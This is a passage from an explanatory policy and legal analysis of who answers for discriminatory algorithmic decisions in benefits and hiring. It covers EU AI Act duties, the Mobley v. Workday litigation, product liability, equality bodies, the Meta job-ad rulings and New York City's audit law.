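Article 22 is of limited use when a person plays a real part in the decision. The AI Act covers those cases as well, because it regulates high-risk systems that merely assist in decisions. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Under Article 26, deployers must:

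- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, where they control them;
- tell people that they are subject to a system that makes or assists in decisions about them;
- suspend the system and alert the provider and the regulator if they have reason to think that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

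If these duties already applied to Marin's agency, it would have broken several of them. Its managers treated the score as close to proof, contrary to the manual. Giving a caseworker eleven minutes is hardly adequate support, and the letter did not mention the score. The outdated record is less clear-cut. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative, but Article 26 does not mention accuracy, so Marin would have to rely on the GDPR, which requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date.

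Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the agency could not withhold an explanation of Marin's score on the ground that a caseworker had signed the refusal. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

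### Assessing the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written analysis of whose rights a system may harm and how they will prevent or deal with this, before they first use it. It has six elements:

| What the deployer must describe | What Marin's agency might have written |
|---|---|
| How it will use the system in its own procedures | The software scores each claim, and a caseworker decides after seeing the score and any red label |
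| How long and how often it will use the system | For every new claim, until the contract with the supplier ends |
| Which people and groups it is likely to affect | All applicants, especially those who move often, such as tenants on short leases, recent migrants and people who have left a violent partner |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Wrongful refusals, arrears and eviction, and possible indirect discrimination against migrants |
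| How people will oversee the system | Who checks flagged claims, how much time they have, and when they must give reasons |
| What it will do if harm occurs | Who can suspend the scoring, how claimants can complain, and whether payments continue during an appeal |

The exercise might have exposed the problem before Marin applied, because someone would have had to write down that caseworkers give reasons only when they disagree with the software. If the agency had also asked its data supplier about errors, it would have learned that about one address record in thirty was out of date, which means roughly 300 mistakes in every 9,000 claims.

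The duty to carry out the assessment applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Other private deployers are exempt, and so is anyone using AI to run critical infrastructure such as electricity networks. A city agency therefore has to assess its benefits software, while a supermarket chain that screens thousands of job applicants with AI does not, even though hiring is also a high-risk use.

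The 2026 amendment reduced the paperwork without changing the six elements or the list of deployers. Many deployers must already write a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and they can now copy the relevant parts into the new document or refer to them. However, an assessment written to address privacy may contain little about eviction.

A more serious weakness is that deployers assess themselves. The agency must send the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, but Article 27 does not require the authority's approval or any consultation with tenants. An agency with a target for cutting fraud may also be slow to look for wrongful refusals, because each unappealed refusal counts as a saving.

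### Software as an excuse

Connecticut has put the argument about delegation into law more directly. The governor signed Senate Bill 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation*. The act amended the state's employment discrimination law so that, since 1 October, an employer's use of automated decision technology has been "not a defense to a complaint" (quoted in Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*). For example, an employer accused of discriminating against older applicants cannot defend itself by saying that the software ranked them.

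A court may still consider evidence of the employer's anti-bias testing or similar efforts, as Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* explains. This gives employers a good reason to test, provided that judges look at the quality of the tests. The clause leaves open whether the supplier is liable too, a question that job applicants have raised in a US lawsuit against the software company Workday.

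The act's disclosure rules are weaker. From October 2027, employers must tell applicants and employees when such technology makes an employment decision or is a "substantial factor" in it, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Only the state's attorney general can enforce this duty, so applicants who never receive the notice cannot sue over it. People who do not know that software ranked them are less likely to bring a discrimination complaint, where the ban on this defence would help them.

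### Buying what one cannot inspect

Deployers often object that they cannot examine how the systems they buy work. South Wales Police could not obtain the manufacturer's training data, and the CJEU accepted that lenders generally cannot explain a credit agency's score. Even the impact assessment relies partly on what the provider discloses about risks. It can seem unfair to blame a city agency for a flaw that its supplier concealed.

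The usual reply is that a buyer can refuse to buy without evidence. Ignorance is a poor excuse for a buyer who could have insisted on being told, and the Court of Appeal rejected it in Ed Bridges's case against the police. Marin's city could have insisted on a contract that gave it error rates for different groups, inspection rights and a plain explanation of each score. Legislation gives buyers some support. The AI Act bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that should be in the EU's public database but isn't. Connecticut requires developers to give deployers the information they need to comply, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*.

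Deployers can also learn a lot without seeing the code. The DWP discovered the age disparity in its advances model by comparing the flags with what staff later decided. Marin's managers knew how many refusals failed on appeal but never broke the figures down by ethnic group, though no trade secret prevented them. They could notice the software's mistakes themselves and would need the supplier's help only to find out why it made them.

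The reply is weaker for buyers with little bargaining power. A small town may find only one supplier for its benefits software, and that supplier may refuse to share its test results. The AI Act can also leave a deployer with duties it cannot easily carry out. Under Article 25, an organisation that uses an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's obligations. The original provider must normally help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

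An individual employer may also see too few cases to detect discrimination, especially against small minorities. The hiring tool discussed earlier wrongly rejects half of the qualified applicants with a speech impairment. An employer that receives two hundred applications for a post will see about two people with such an impairment, and perhaps twenty in a year with ten vacancies. Some will be unqualified and many will not disclose the impairment, so even a conscientious employer could easily mistake the pattern for chance. A supplier with five hundred customers of that size could examine about ten thousand such applications a year, if its customers shared their results.

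## The case for holding the company that built the system responsible

A supplier that found such a pattern could also correct it for all five hundred customers with one update, while an employer can only overrule the tool case by case or stop using it. People who want to hold providers responsible start from this difference. Providers choose the data and the design, and they usually know the error rates before anyone else. In Ilse Marin's case, the software company's staff decided how much changes of address should count in the score. If the company has sold the same software to thirty cities, people who move often may be losing benefits in all of them.

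Similar reasoning shaped the law on dangerous products. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle had exploded in a waitress's hand, and the California judge Roger Traynor argued in a separate opinion that the manufacturer should pay even if nobody could prove negligence. Manufacturers can anticipate some hazards and stop others from recurring, while customers cannot. They can also insure against the cost and spread it over everyone who buys the product. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi later argued more generally that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. That is usually the provider when the harm comes from a flaw in a trained model, but it is the agency when the harm comes from giving Marin's caseworker eleven minutes for each file.

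An applicant rejected by a biased recruiter can try another employer, but if a popular hiring tool underrates them, the next employer may use the same tool. The provider earns money from every employer that uses it, so it seems fair that the provider should bear some of the cost when the tool goes wrong.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California is testing how far US discrimination law supports this argument. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its recruitment platform and been rejected every time. One employer rejected him without an interview for a job he was already doing as a contractor, according to the law firm blog Law and the Workplace (2024). Some rejections came in the middle of the night or within an hour of his application.

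Workday was not the employer in any of these cases, and US employment discrimination law mainly binds employers, employment agencies and unions. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that the law covered Workday. He tried again, arguing that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an employer's agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) records that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting him.

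On 12 July 2024 Lin accepted the argument about agents. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. Lin saw no meaningful difference between software and people who make such decisions. Otherwise, she reasoned, employers could delegate the task to a discriminatory program and its maker would escape liability. She let the disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed the intentional discrimination claims and the theory that Workday was an employment agency.

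Lin also set a limit, reasoning that a company that sells spreadsheets is not liable if an employer uses one to filter out older applicants, because the spreadsheet plays no part in determining whom to hire. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools likewise "do not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. However, Mobley's complaint quoted the company's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Seyfarth, a law firm, doubted that most employers would describe their use of such tools as delegation.

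The 2024 ruling decided only whether the case could continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates.

### From one applicant to 15,000

Four other applicants over 40 joined Mobley, and in May 2025 Lin allowed them to invite more people to join the age claim, for reasons given in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Preliminary certification only means that potential members receive notice of the case, and they must opt in to take part. The group covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. It includes them only if the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically.

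Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". In July 2025 she added applicants whom HiredScore's AI features had assessed, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday had argued that HiredScore was a separate product it had acquired later.

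The next important ruling, on 22 June 2026, concerned California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the Act could not protect people outside California who applied for jobs in other states and countries. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin disagreed because the company allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Workday also argued that it could not be liable under the Act if its customer was not. Lin rejected this too, because an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct under California law, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains. If her reasoning survives, a provider could be liable under its home state's law for discrimination against applicants almost anywhere.

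The same ruling allowed a claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, who alleges that the software can infer illness from gaps in employment history. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

The age claim could also fail on a later appeal without settling whether the software was fair. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the disparate impact rule in the age discrimination statute protects employees but not job applicants. Judge Lin took the opposite view and then refused to let Workday appeal the point before the end of the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

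In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action over alleged discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. The class would include applicants without requiring them to opt in. The plaintiffs argue that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces, so it learns to prefer similar people. Workday disputes this. Citing testimony from a Workday witness, the plaintiffs say its recruitment software handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024 (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026, citing Reuters).

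Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In the first, Workday opposes the class action, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. In the second, Workday asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It claims there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of them. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

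The plaintiffs' lawyers have argued that the applicants, despite their different jobs and employers, share one complaint, which is that Workday's AI made them all compete on unequal terms. Lin accepted this for the preliminary stage in 2025, reasoning that the injury is the loss of an equal chance, so applicants need not show that they would have got the job. She will apply a stricter test after the hearing on both motions on 9 March 2027.

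### Why causation is hard to prove

Workday's comparison of employers is weaker than it looks. There was only about one offer for every thirteen applications in 2024, so most applicants can expect rejection or silence whether or not an employer uses AI. The plaintiffs claim that older applicants fare worse than younger ones where the AI is on, and that cannot be tested with a list of rejections from older applicants. But if the figures are right, fewer than one in five of the employers in the comparison had enabled a disputed feature, so many of the 15,000 may not belong in the collective.

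The problem is harder because employers configure and use the same system differently. Suppose a hiring tool rates 40 percent of younger applicants as good matches, but only 30 percent of equally qualified older ones. At an employer that interviews only good matches, older applicants are a quarter less likely to get an interview. At a second, recruiters ignore the ratings, so they have no effect. A third has set the tool to skip everyone who graduated before 2000, so the employer's own rule causes the harm. Combined hiring figures for all three would show that older applicants did worse, but not why.

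Under the age discrimination statute, plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that the practice caused it. How large a disparity must be is a statistical question, but the plaintiffs first need records that separate the software's contribution from the employer's:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The features each employer switched on, and when | Whose applications the AI assessed |
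| The score or rank of each application | Whether older applicants received lower ratings |
| Age, or a substitute such as graduation year | Who belongs to the older group |
| The employer's own filters and settings | Whether the disparity comes from the employer's criteria |
| What recruiters did after seeing the result | Whether a low rating reduced someone's chances |

Workday holds much of this information. It told the court in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled AI features, and that with a customer's consent it could retrieve the scores from one of its tools. It also hosts the applicants' data, though its contracts forbid it to look at their confidential details except under a court order. The obvious gap is age, which Workday now says is missing from the data it handed over. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age for that reason and declined to give an opinion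 on causation. Lin had suggested using graduation year as a substitute for age.

A more direct test would be to rerun the software on the same applications, changing only the graduation year and other signs of age. A change in the ratings would be strong evidence against the provider, because no employer's decision would be involved. The test could miss subtler effects, such as the tool favouring recent training courses that fewer older people have taken, and it requires access to the software. Brian Patterson of the law firm Bracewell (2025) said that most AI tools are "black boxes" that make bias testing nearly impossible. Employers can still detect unequal outcomes by counting them, but his point is fair when it comes to finding the causes.

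### The provider's duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers to look for such problems before they sell a high-risk system. It also applies to foreign companies if people use the system's output in the EU, so Workday's European customers would not have to rely on Californian law. The duties start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life by identifying known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reducing them, and testing whether the measures work. The provider must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the text published by Osborne Clarke defines as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Marin's software company could not rely solely on its manual, which recommended the score only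 for choosing files to check, because it should have expected hurried caseworkers to treat a high score as a reason to refuse. Promotional material also helps to define the intended purpose, so a brochure that promised automatic refusals could make them part of that purpose despite a cautious manual.

The next four articles concern data and information:

- Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose under strict conditions.
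- Article 11 requires technical documentation, which must be ready before the system goes on sale and stay up to date.
- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace how it worked.
- Article 13 requires instructions that tell deployers how accurate the system is, which risks to expect and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

Under these rules, the supplier of the hiring tool that rejects applicants with a speech impairment should have checked whether its data included enough people with such impairments and warned employers about the result. The documents and logs could also contain some of the evidence that Mobley's lawyers need, although Article 12 does not require anyone to record applicants' ages.

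Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting these requirements. The provider must also run a quality management system, have the product assessed, declare that it complies with the Act, register it in an EU database where required, and correct faults. For hiring and benefits software, however, the provider does the assessment itself, and no independent body has to check the product before it goes on sale. Regulators can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act gives someone like Marin no right to compensation.

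### What product liability leaves out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with compensation and applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and follows Traynor in making the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. A contract cannot exclude this liability towards the injured person, which removes one of the barriers Nissenbaum described in 1996.

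The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the person uses the property only for work, and the loss of data that the person does not use for work at all. According to the preamble, discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves trigger liability under the directive, though people may still claim for them under other laws. Marin's arrears are a financial loss. If the refusal had caused a diagnosed depression, she would have suffered a type of harm the directive covers, but she would still need to persuade a court that a misleading score made the software unsafe.

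This is unfortunate for people like Mobley, because the directive's rules on evidence would help them. A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence it holds, while protecting its trade secrets. The court presumes that the product is defective if the company refuses, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

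In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered some of the missing harms. It dealt with claims based on fault, including claims for discrimination where national law allowed compensation. Courts could have ordered providers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the system's output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the harm.

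In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, had wanted to keep it. Victims of discrimination can still sue under national law, often with help from EU rules that shift the burden of proof, but those rules were written mainly with employers and service providers in mind. A European applicant may therefore find it easier to sue the employer than the company whose software caused the discrimination.

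### Models built for any purpose

Providers have a better defence when customers can use their product for almost anything. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, cannot know whether a customer will use it to draft letters or to rank benefit claims. Holding the developer responsible for every use would mean blaming it for decisions it never saw.

The AI Act places responsibility on whoever decides what a system is for. Under Article 25, a deployer or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system. If Marin's agency replaced its scoring software with a general chatbot that rated each claim for fraud, the agency itself would have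 to manage the risks, write the documentation and assess the resulting system.

This seems right for the choice of purpose, which the agency made, but less so for flaws in the model, because the agency did not choose the training data and cannot retrain it. The original provider can avoid its duty to help by clearly ruling out high-risk uses, and a developer that sells to millions of customers has a strong reason to do so in its terms.

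Developers can also foresee that chatbots will be used to assess people. By Thompson's standard for negligence, it is enough that the developer should have known that customers would probably use its model to sort applicants of some kind. The developer can test in advance whether changing only the name on an application changes the model's rating. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build these models into other systems documentation of what the models can and cannot do, although free and open-source models are partly exempt.

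The Product Liability Directive deals with shared responsibility more simply. If a defective model makes a larger product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the model's developer or the company that built it into the product, and the two companies can then divide the cost. Marin would not have to work out which company made the mistake, but she could bring the claim only if she had suffered an injury, property damage or data loss.

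## The case for independent equality bodies and regulators

A right to compensation does not help people who never learn that software assessed them. Ilse Marin's letter mentioned neither her score nor the address record. Zuiderveen Borgesius observed in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018) that people often cannot see why a system made a decision, and so struggle to tell whether it discriminated against them. Supporters of equality bodies and regulators conclude that a public institution should look for such mistakes without waiting for a complaint.

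Supporters of independent oversight also argue that companies and ministries should not judge themselves, since neither gains much from finding its own mistakes. *Onderzoek onder werkgevers naar werving- en selectie-algoritmes*, a survey of Dutch employers by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, found that employers hardly ever checked their recruitment algorithms for fairness. Almost all of them used algorithms to some extent in recruitment, mostly by advertising on platforms such as LinkedIn, and about 12 percent used algorithms to select applicants.

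A standing body can also compare cases. Marin's appeal body saw only her file. An equality body that heard from tenants rejected in five cities where the same software was used might notice that all of them had moved often, and could ask the company how much a change of address counted.

In the 1980s St George's, a London medical school, sorted applications with a computer program that imitated the staff's earlier choices. As Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts, the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff had done so. The Commission for Racial Equality, then Britain's equality body for race, investigated and reported in 1988 that as many as 60 applicants a year might have missed an interview for this reason. Applicants could not have learned this from their rejection letters. However, the Commission itself learned of the program from two doctors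 at the school.

### Who can do what

Four kinds of public body could take an interest in Marin's refusal:

| Body | Its usual powers in EU countries | What it could do about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Equality body | Investigate discrimination, advise victims, issue opinions or decisions, and take part in court cases | Compare refusals of migrants with refusals of other tenants |
| Data protection authority | Inspect organisations, order them to correct data or stop using it, and fine them | Make the data supplier correct the old record, and examine whether the score was the real decision |
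| Ombudsman | Examine complaints about public administration and recommend a remedy | Criticise the two-line letter and the five-month wait |
| Market surveillance authority | Demand documents about AI systems, order corrections or a withdrawal from the market, and fine companies | Check the company's testing and the agency's human oversight, once those duties apply |

Data protection authorities have the strongest powers in practice. The Dutch authority, for example, fined the tax administration over the childcare benefits scandal. But these authorities oversee the use of personal data, and a system can process accurate data lawfully and still put a minority at a disadvantage. An equality body is more likely to look for that disadvantage, though it often has weaker powers to act on what it finds.

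### The equality body directives

The EU tried to strengthen equality bodies with two directives in May 2024. Its earlier laws had required every member state to have such a body but left the details to governments, and many of the bodies lacked money, independence or powers. Directive 2024/1500 covers equality between women and men at work. *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* sets the same standards for other kinds of discrimination, including discrimination based on ethnic origin, disability and age.

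Under Article 3, equality bodies must not take instructions from the government or anyone else, and must control their own spending and staffing. Article 4 requires governments to give them the people, technology and money they need for all their tasks. The preamble says these resources should let them assess whether automated systems comply with non-discrimination rules. The European Parliament's *Union of equality* notes, in its summary of the directive on women and men, that governments must also consult equality bodies on relevant laws and policies and let them publish recommendations. An equality body could therefore object to a benefits scoring scheme before it started.

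Because victims often lack evidence, Article 8 requires that an equality body investigating a case have effective rights to obtain the information and documents it needs to establish whether discrimination occurred. Article 9 requires that it be able to give a reasoned conclusion, with measures to remedy any discrimination and prevent it from happening again. Article 10 gives it the right to submit observations to a court and to take part in cases in at least one of three ways: suing on behalf of victims, supporting victims who sue, or suing in its own name in the public interest.

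An equality body's power to sue in its own name matters most for people who do not know that software rejected them. The preamble cites a 2008 CJEU judgment in a case that Belgium's equality body brought against Feryn, a company that installed doors. A Feryn director had said publicly that the company would not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. The court held that this was discrimination even though nobody had identified an applicant the company had turned away. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring tool that marks down minority applicants, if the equality body can prove that it does.

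However, a government can comply with the directive without allowing such lawsuits, because it may choose one of the other two options. An equality body in that country would still need a named victim before it could go to court. The government may also make the body's conclusions non-binding and assign investigations to a different authority, which only has to share its results on request.

The directive does not extend the underlying discrimination laws either. EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination at work, in social security and in housing, but it prohibits discrimination based on disability, age, religion or sexual orientation only at work. If the software had penalised disabled tenants instead of migrants, EU law would not guarantee that any equality body could examine it. *Legal Digest Understanding the New EU Directives on Standards for Equality Bodies* (2024), from Equinet, the European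 network of equality bodies, stresses that the standards are minimums and urges governments to go beyond them.

Most governments have not shown that they meet even the directives' minimum standards, which they had until 19 June 2026 to put into national law. In July the Commission opened proceedings against 22 of the 27 member states, including Germany, France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, for failing to report that they had done so completely (European Commission, *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*, 2026). The governments had two months to respond. *The EU takes legal action against Member States* (2026), published by ENIL, a network of disabled people's organisations, explains that the Commission can next issue a formal opinion and then go to the CJEU, which can impose financial penalties, although most cases end earlier. A missing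 notification does not prove that a country's equality body is weak. The Dutch body, for example, had already ruled against one of the world's largest technology companies.

### Articles 77 and 85 of the AI Act

An equality body investigating a hiring tool would want the provider's test results and the records of how the tool had worked. Article 77 of the AI Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to such material. SpringLex's *Article 77 Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* (2024) reproduces the original wording, and the 2026 amendment changed it before it began to apply:

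| | Original Article 77 | Since the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| How the body obtains documents | It requests them itself and informs the market surveillance authority | It asks the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the provider or deployer if necessary |
| What it can obtain | Documentation | Information and documentation, in machine-readable form |
| Which systems | High-risk uses such as hiring, benefits and policing | Any system for which the Act requires the material |
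| Deadline for an answer | None | "Without undue delay" |

Under a power the amendment left unchanged, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system if the documents do not show whether someone has violated fundamental rights law. The authority must closely involve the body in the tests. The tests could be more useful than the documents, because the authority could order the system to be rerun with altered graduation years, which outsiders cannot do without access to the software.

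In the preamble to the amendment, the European Union's legislators said they wanted to strengthen cooperation and clarify which bodies benefit from the article. They added that an equality body keeps any power it already has under other laws to question a company directly. The new route has some practical appeal because a company receives requests through one authority instead of several, and that authority may already have the file.

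In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), digital rights and human rights groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now, accept that the clarification about existing powers is better than nothing. But they argue that having to go through another authority will cause friction and delay and weaken independent oversight, above all of systems that the police and migration authorities use. The effect will vary by country. An equality body with strong investigative powers of its own can bypass the other authority, while a weak one will depend on it, even though its staff may know more about product safety than about discrimination. The equality body directives were supposed to provide the stronger powers, but most governments are late in implementing them.

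Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. Marin or a tenants' association could do so without proving that they had lost money. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not require it to decide Marin's case or award her anything. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must tell complainants how their complaint is progressing, and they can go to court if it does nothing for three months.

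Both articles have applied since August 2026, but for now they are of little use against hiring or benefits software. An equality body that requests the documents today may find that, because of the postponement, nobody has been required to write them yet.

### The ruling on Facebook's job advertisements

Global Witness, an international campaign group, ran advertisements for real jobs on Facebook in 2022 and 2023. The tests covered the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, according to a CNN story carried by KVIA. The group did not ask Facebook to favour men or women, so its own choices could not explain an imbalance. Men still saw 90.9 percent of the advertisements for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6 percent of those for stereotypically female jobs such as preschool teacher. These figures come from MediaLaws' *Impact of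 Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, and Global Witness took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. They did not need to find a woman who would have become a mechanic if she had seen the advertisement. Finding one would probably have been very hard, because people don't know which advertisements Facebook has not shown them.

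The Institute considered the evidence strong enough to presume discrimination, so Meta, Facebook's owner, had to disprove it. Meta acknowledged that its algorithm can use data about gender but did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotypes. The algorithm learns from clicks. If more men than women click on job advertisements for mechanics, it shows them to more men, and women then have fewer chances to click. On 18 February 2025 the Institute ruled that Meta had discriminated indirectly on grounds of gender. It also said that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm and counteract any stereotyping, according to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, published by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira.

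Neither the complainants nor the Institute needed to see Meta's code, so trade secrets do not always make discrimination impossible to prove. But the method works only for systems to which outsiders can submit test cases. Campaigners cannot do this with Marin's benefits software.

The ruling does not bind Meta. The Institute cannot fine a company, award damages or order it to change an algorithm. It can ask a court to prohibit conduct that violates equal treatment law, but it has seldom used this power. If women sued Meta, they could cite the ruling, and a judge would probably take it seriously but could disagree. The complainants said they were considering their next steps and were willing to work with Meta on a fairer system.

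France's Defender of Rights, which is both an ombudsman and an equality body, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 after a complaint by Global Witness and French women's organisations. It recommended that Meta make its job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its measures. Meta replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options", according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

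Meta responded differently when it faced a court in the United States. According to MediaLaws, it settled a Justice Department lawsuit over housing advertisements by agreeing to develop a new system to address discrimination in their delivery. Non-binding opinions can still help a company that wants guidance. In 2023 the dating app Breeze asked the Dutch Institute whether it could adjust its matching algorithm, which it suspected of disadvantaging users with darker skin or a foreign background, and the Institute replied that it could and should. But a company that disputes the Institute's finding, as Meta does, can wait to see whether anyone sues.

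### New York City's audit law

New York City instead requires employers to pay for an outside check. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

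The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants, the "impact ratio" for Black applicants is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and continue to use the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit need not cover age or disability, two of the grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday. Auditors may also leave out any ethnic group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

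For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override human conclusions, and the employer decides whether that describes its own practice. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit uses no such tool, has concluded that the law does not cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

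The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have found out, but it mostly waited for complaints. It received two in the law's first two years, according to *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit that New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published in December 2025. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters went to the wrong place. The department also reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

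One would expect so few complaints if candidates do not know that software rejected them. A regulator that relies on complaints therefore gives up its main advantage over the courts. The fines are also small, up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of use can count as a separate violation. Still, the comptroller's staff found the other cases by looking more carefully at companies the department had already reviewed, without needing new powers or secret documents.

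### Money, overlap and political pressure

Equality bodies and regulators need staff to examine AI systems carefully. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission has had a budget of about £17 million a year for most of the past decade, compared with £70 million when it opened in 2007. It can therefore support only a few cases about AI. It supported Pa Edrisa Manjang, a Black courier who lost access to the Uber Eats app after failed facial recognition checks. Uber paid him a settlement in 2024, so no tribunal ruled on the software. Data protection authorities are larger but overworked. For *GDPR in Practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed their representatives in all 27 member states, and most said they lacked the resources for their tasks.

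The new directives leave equality bodies' budgets to national governments, and it will take years to see which have paid enough. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) adopted common indicators for reporting on how the bodies function, but the first national reports are not due until 2031. Another problem is that few people know whom to contact. The preamble to Directive 2024/1499 cites an EU survey in which 71 percent of respondents from ethnic or immigrant minorities had not heard of any organisation that supports victims of discrimination.

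People who look for help may find too many offices. Ireland named nine bodies under Article 77 in 2024 and fifteen authorities to enforce the AI Act in 2025, with its data protection commission on both lists. In such a country, Marin might complain to one office about the address record, to another about discrimination and to a third about the software, and each could reasonably tell her that another office should handle the main problem. The amended Article 77 requires the authorities to cooperate and assist each other, which will help if they have the staff for it. Overlap also allows a second body to act when the first makes a mistake. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint about SCHUFA, and OQ prevailed only because she could go to court.

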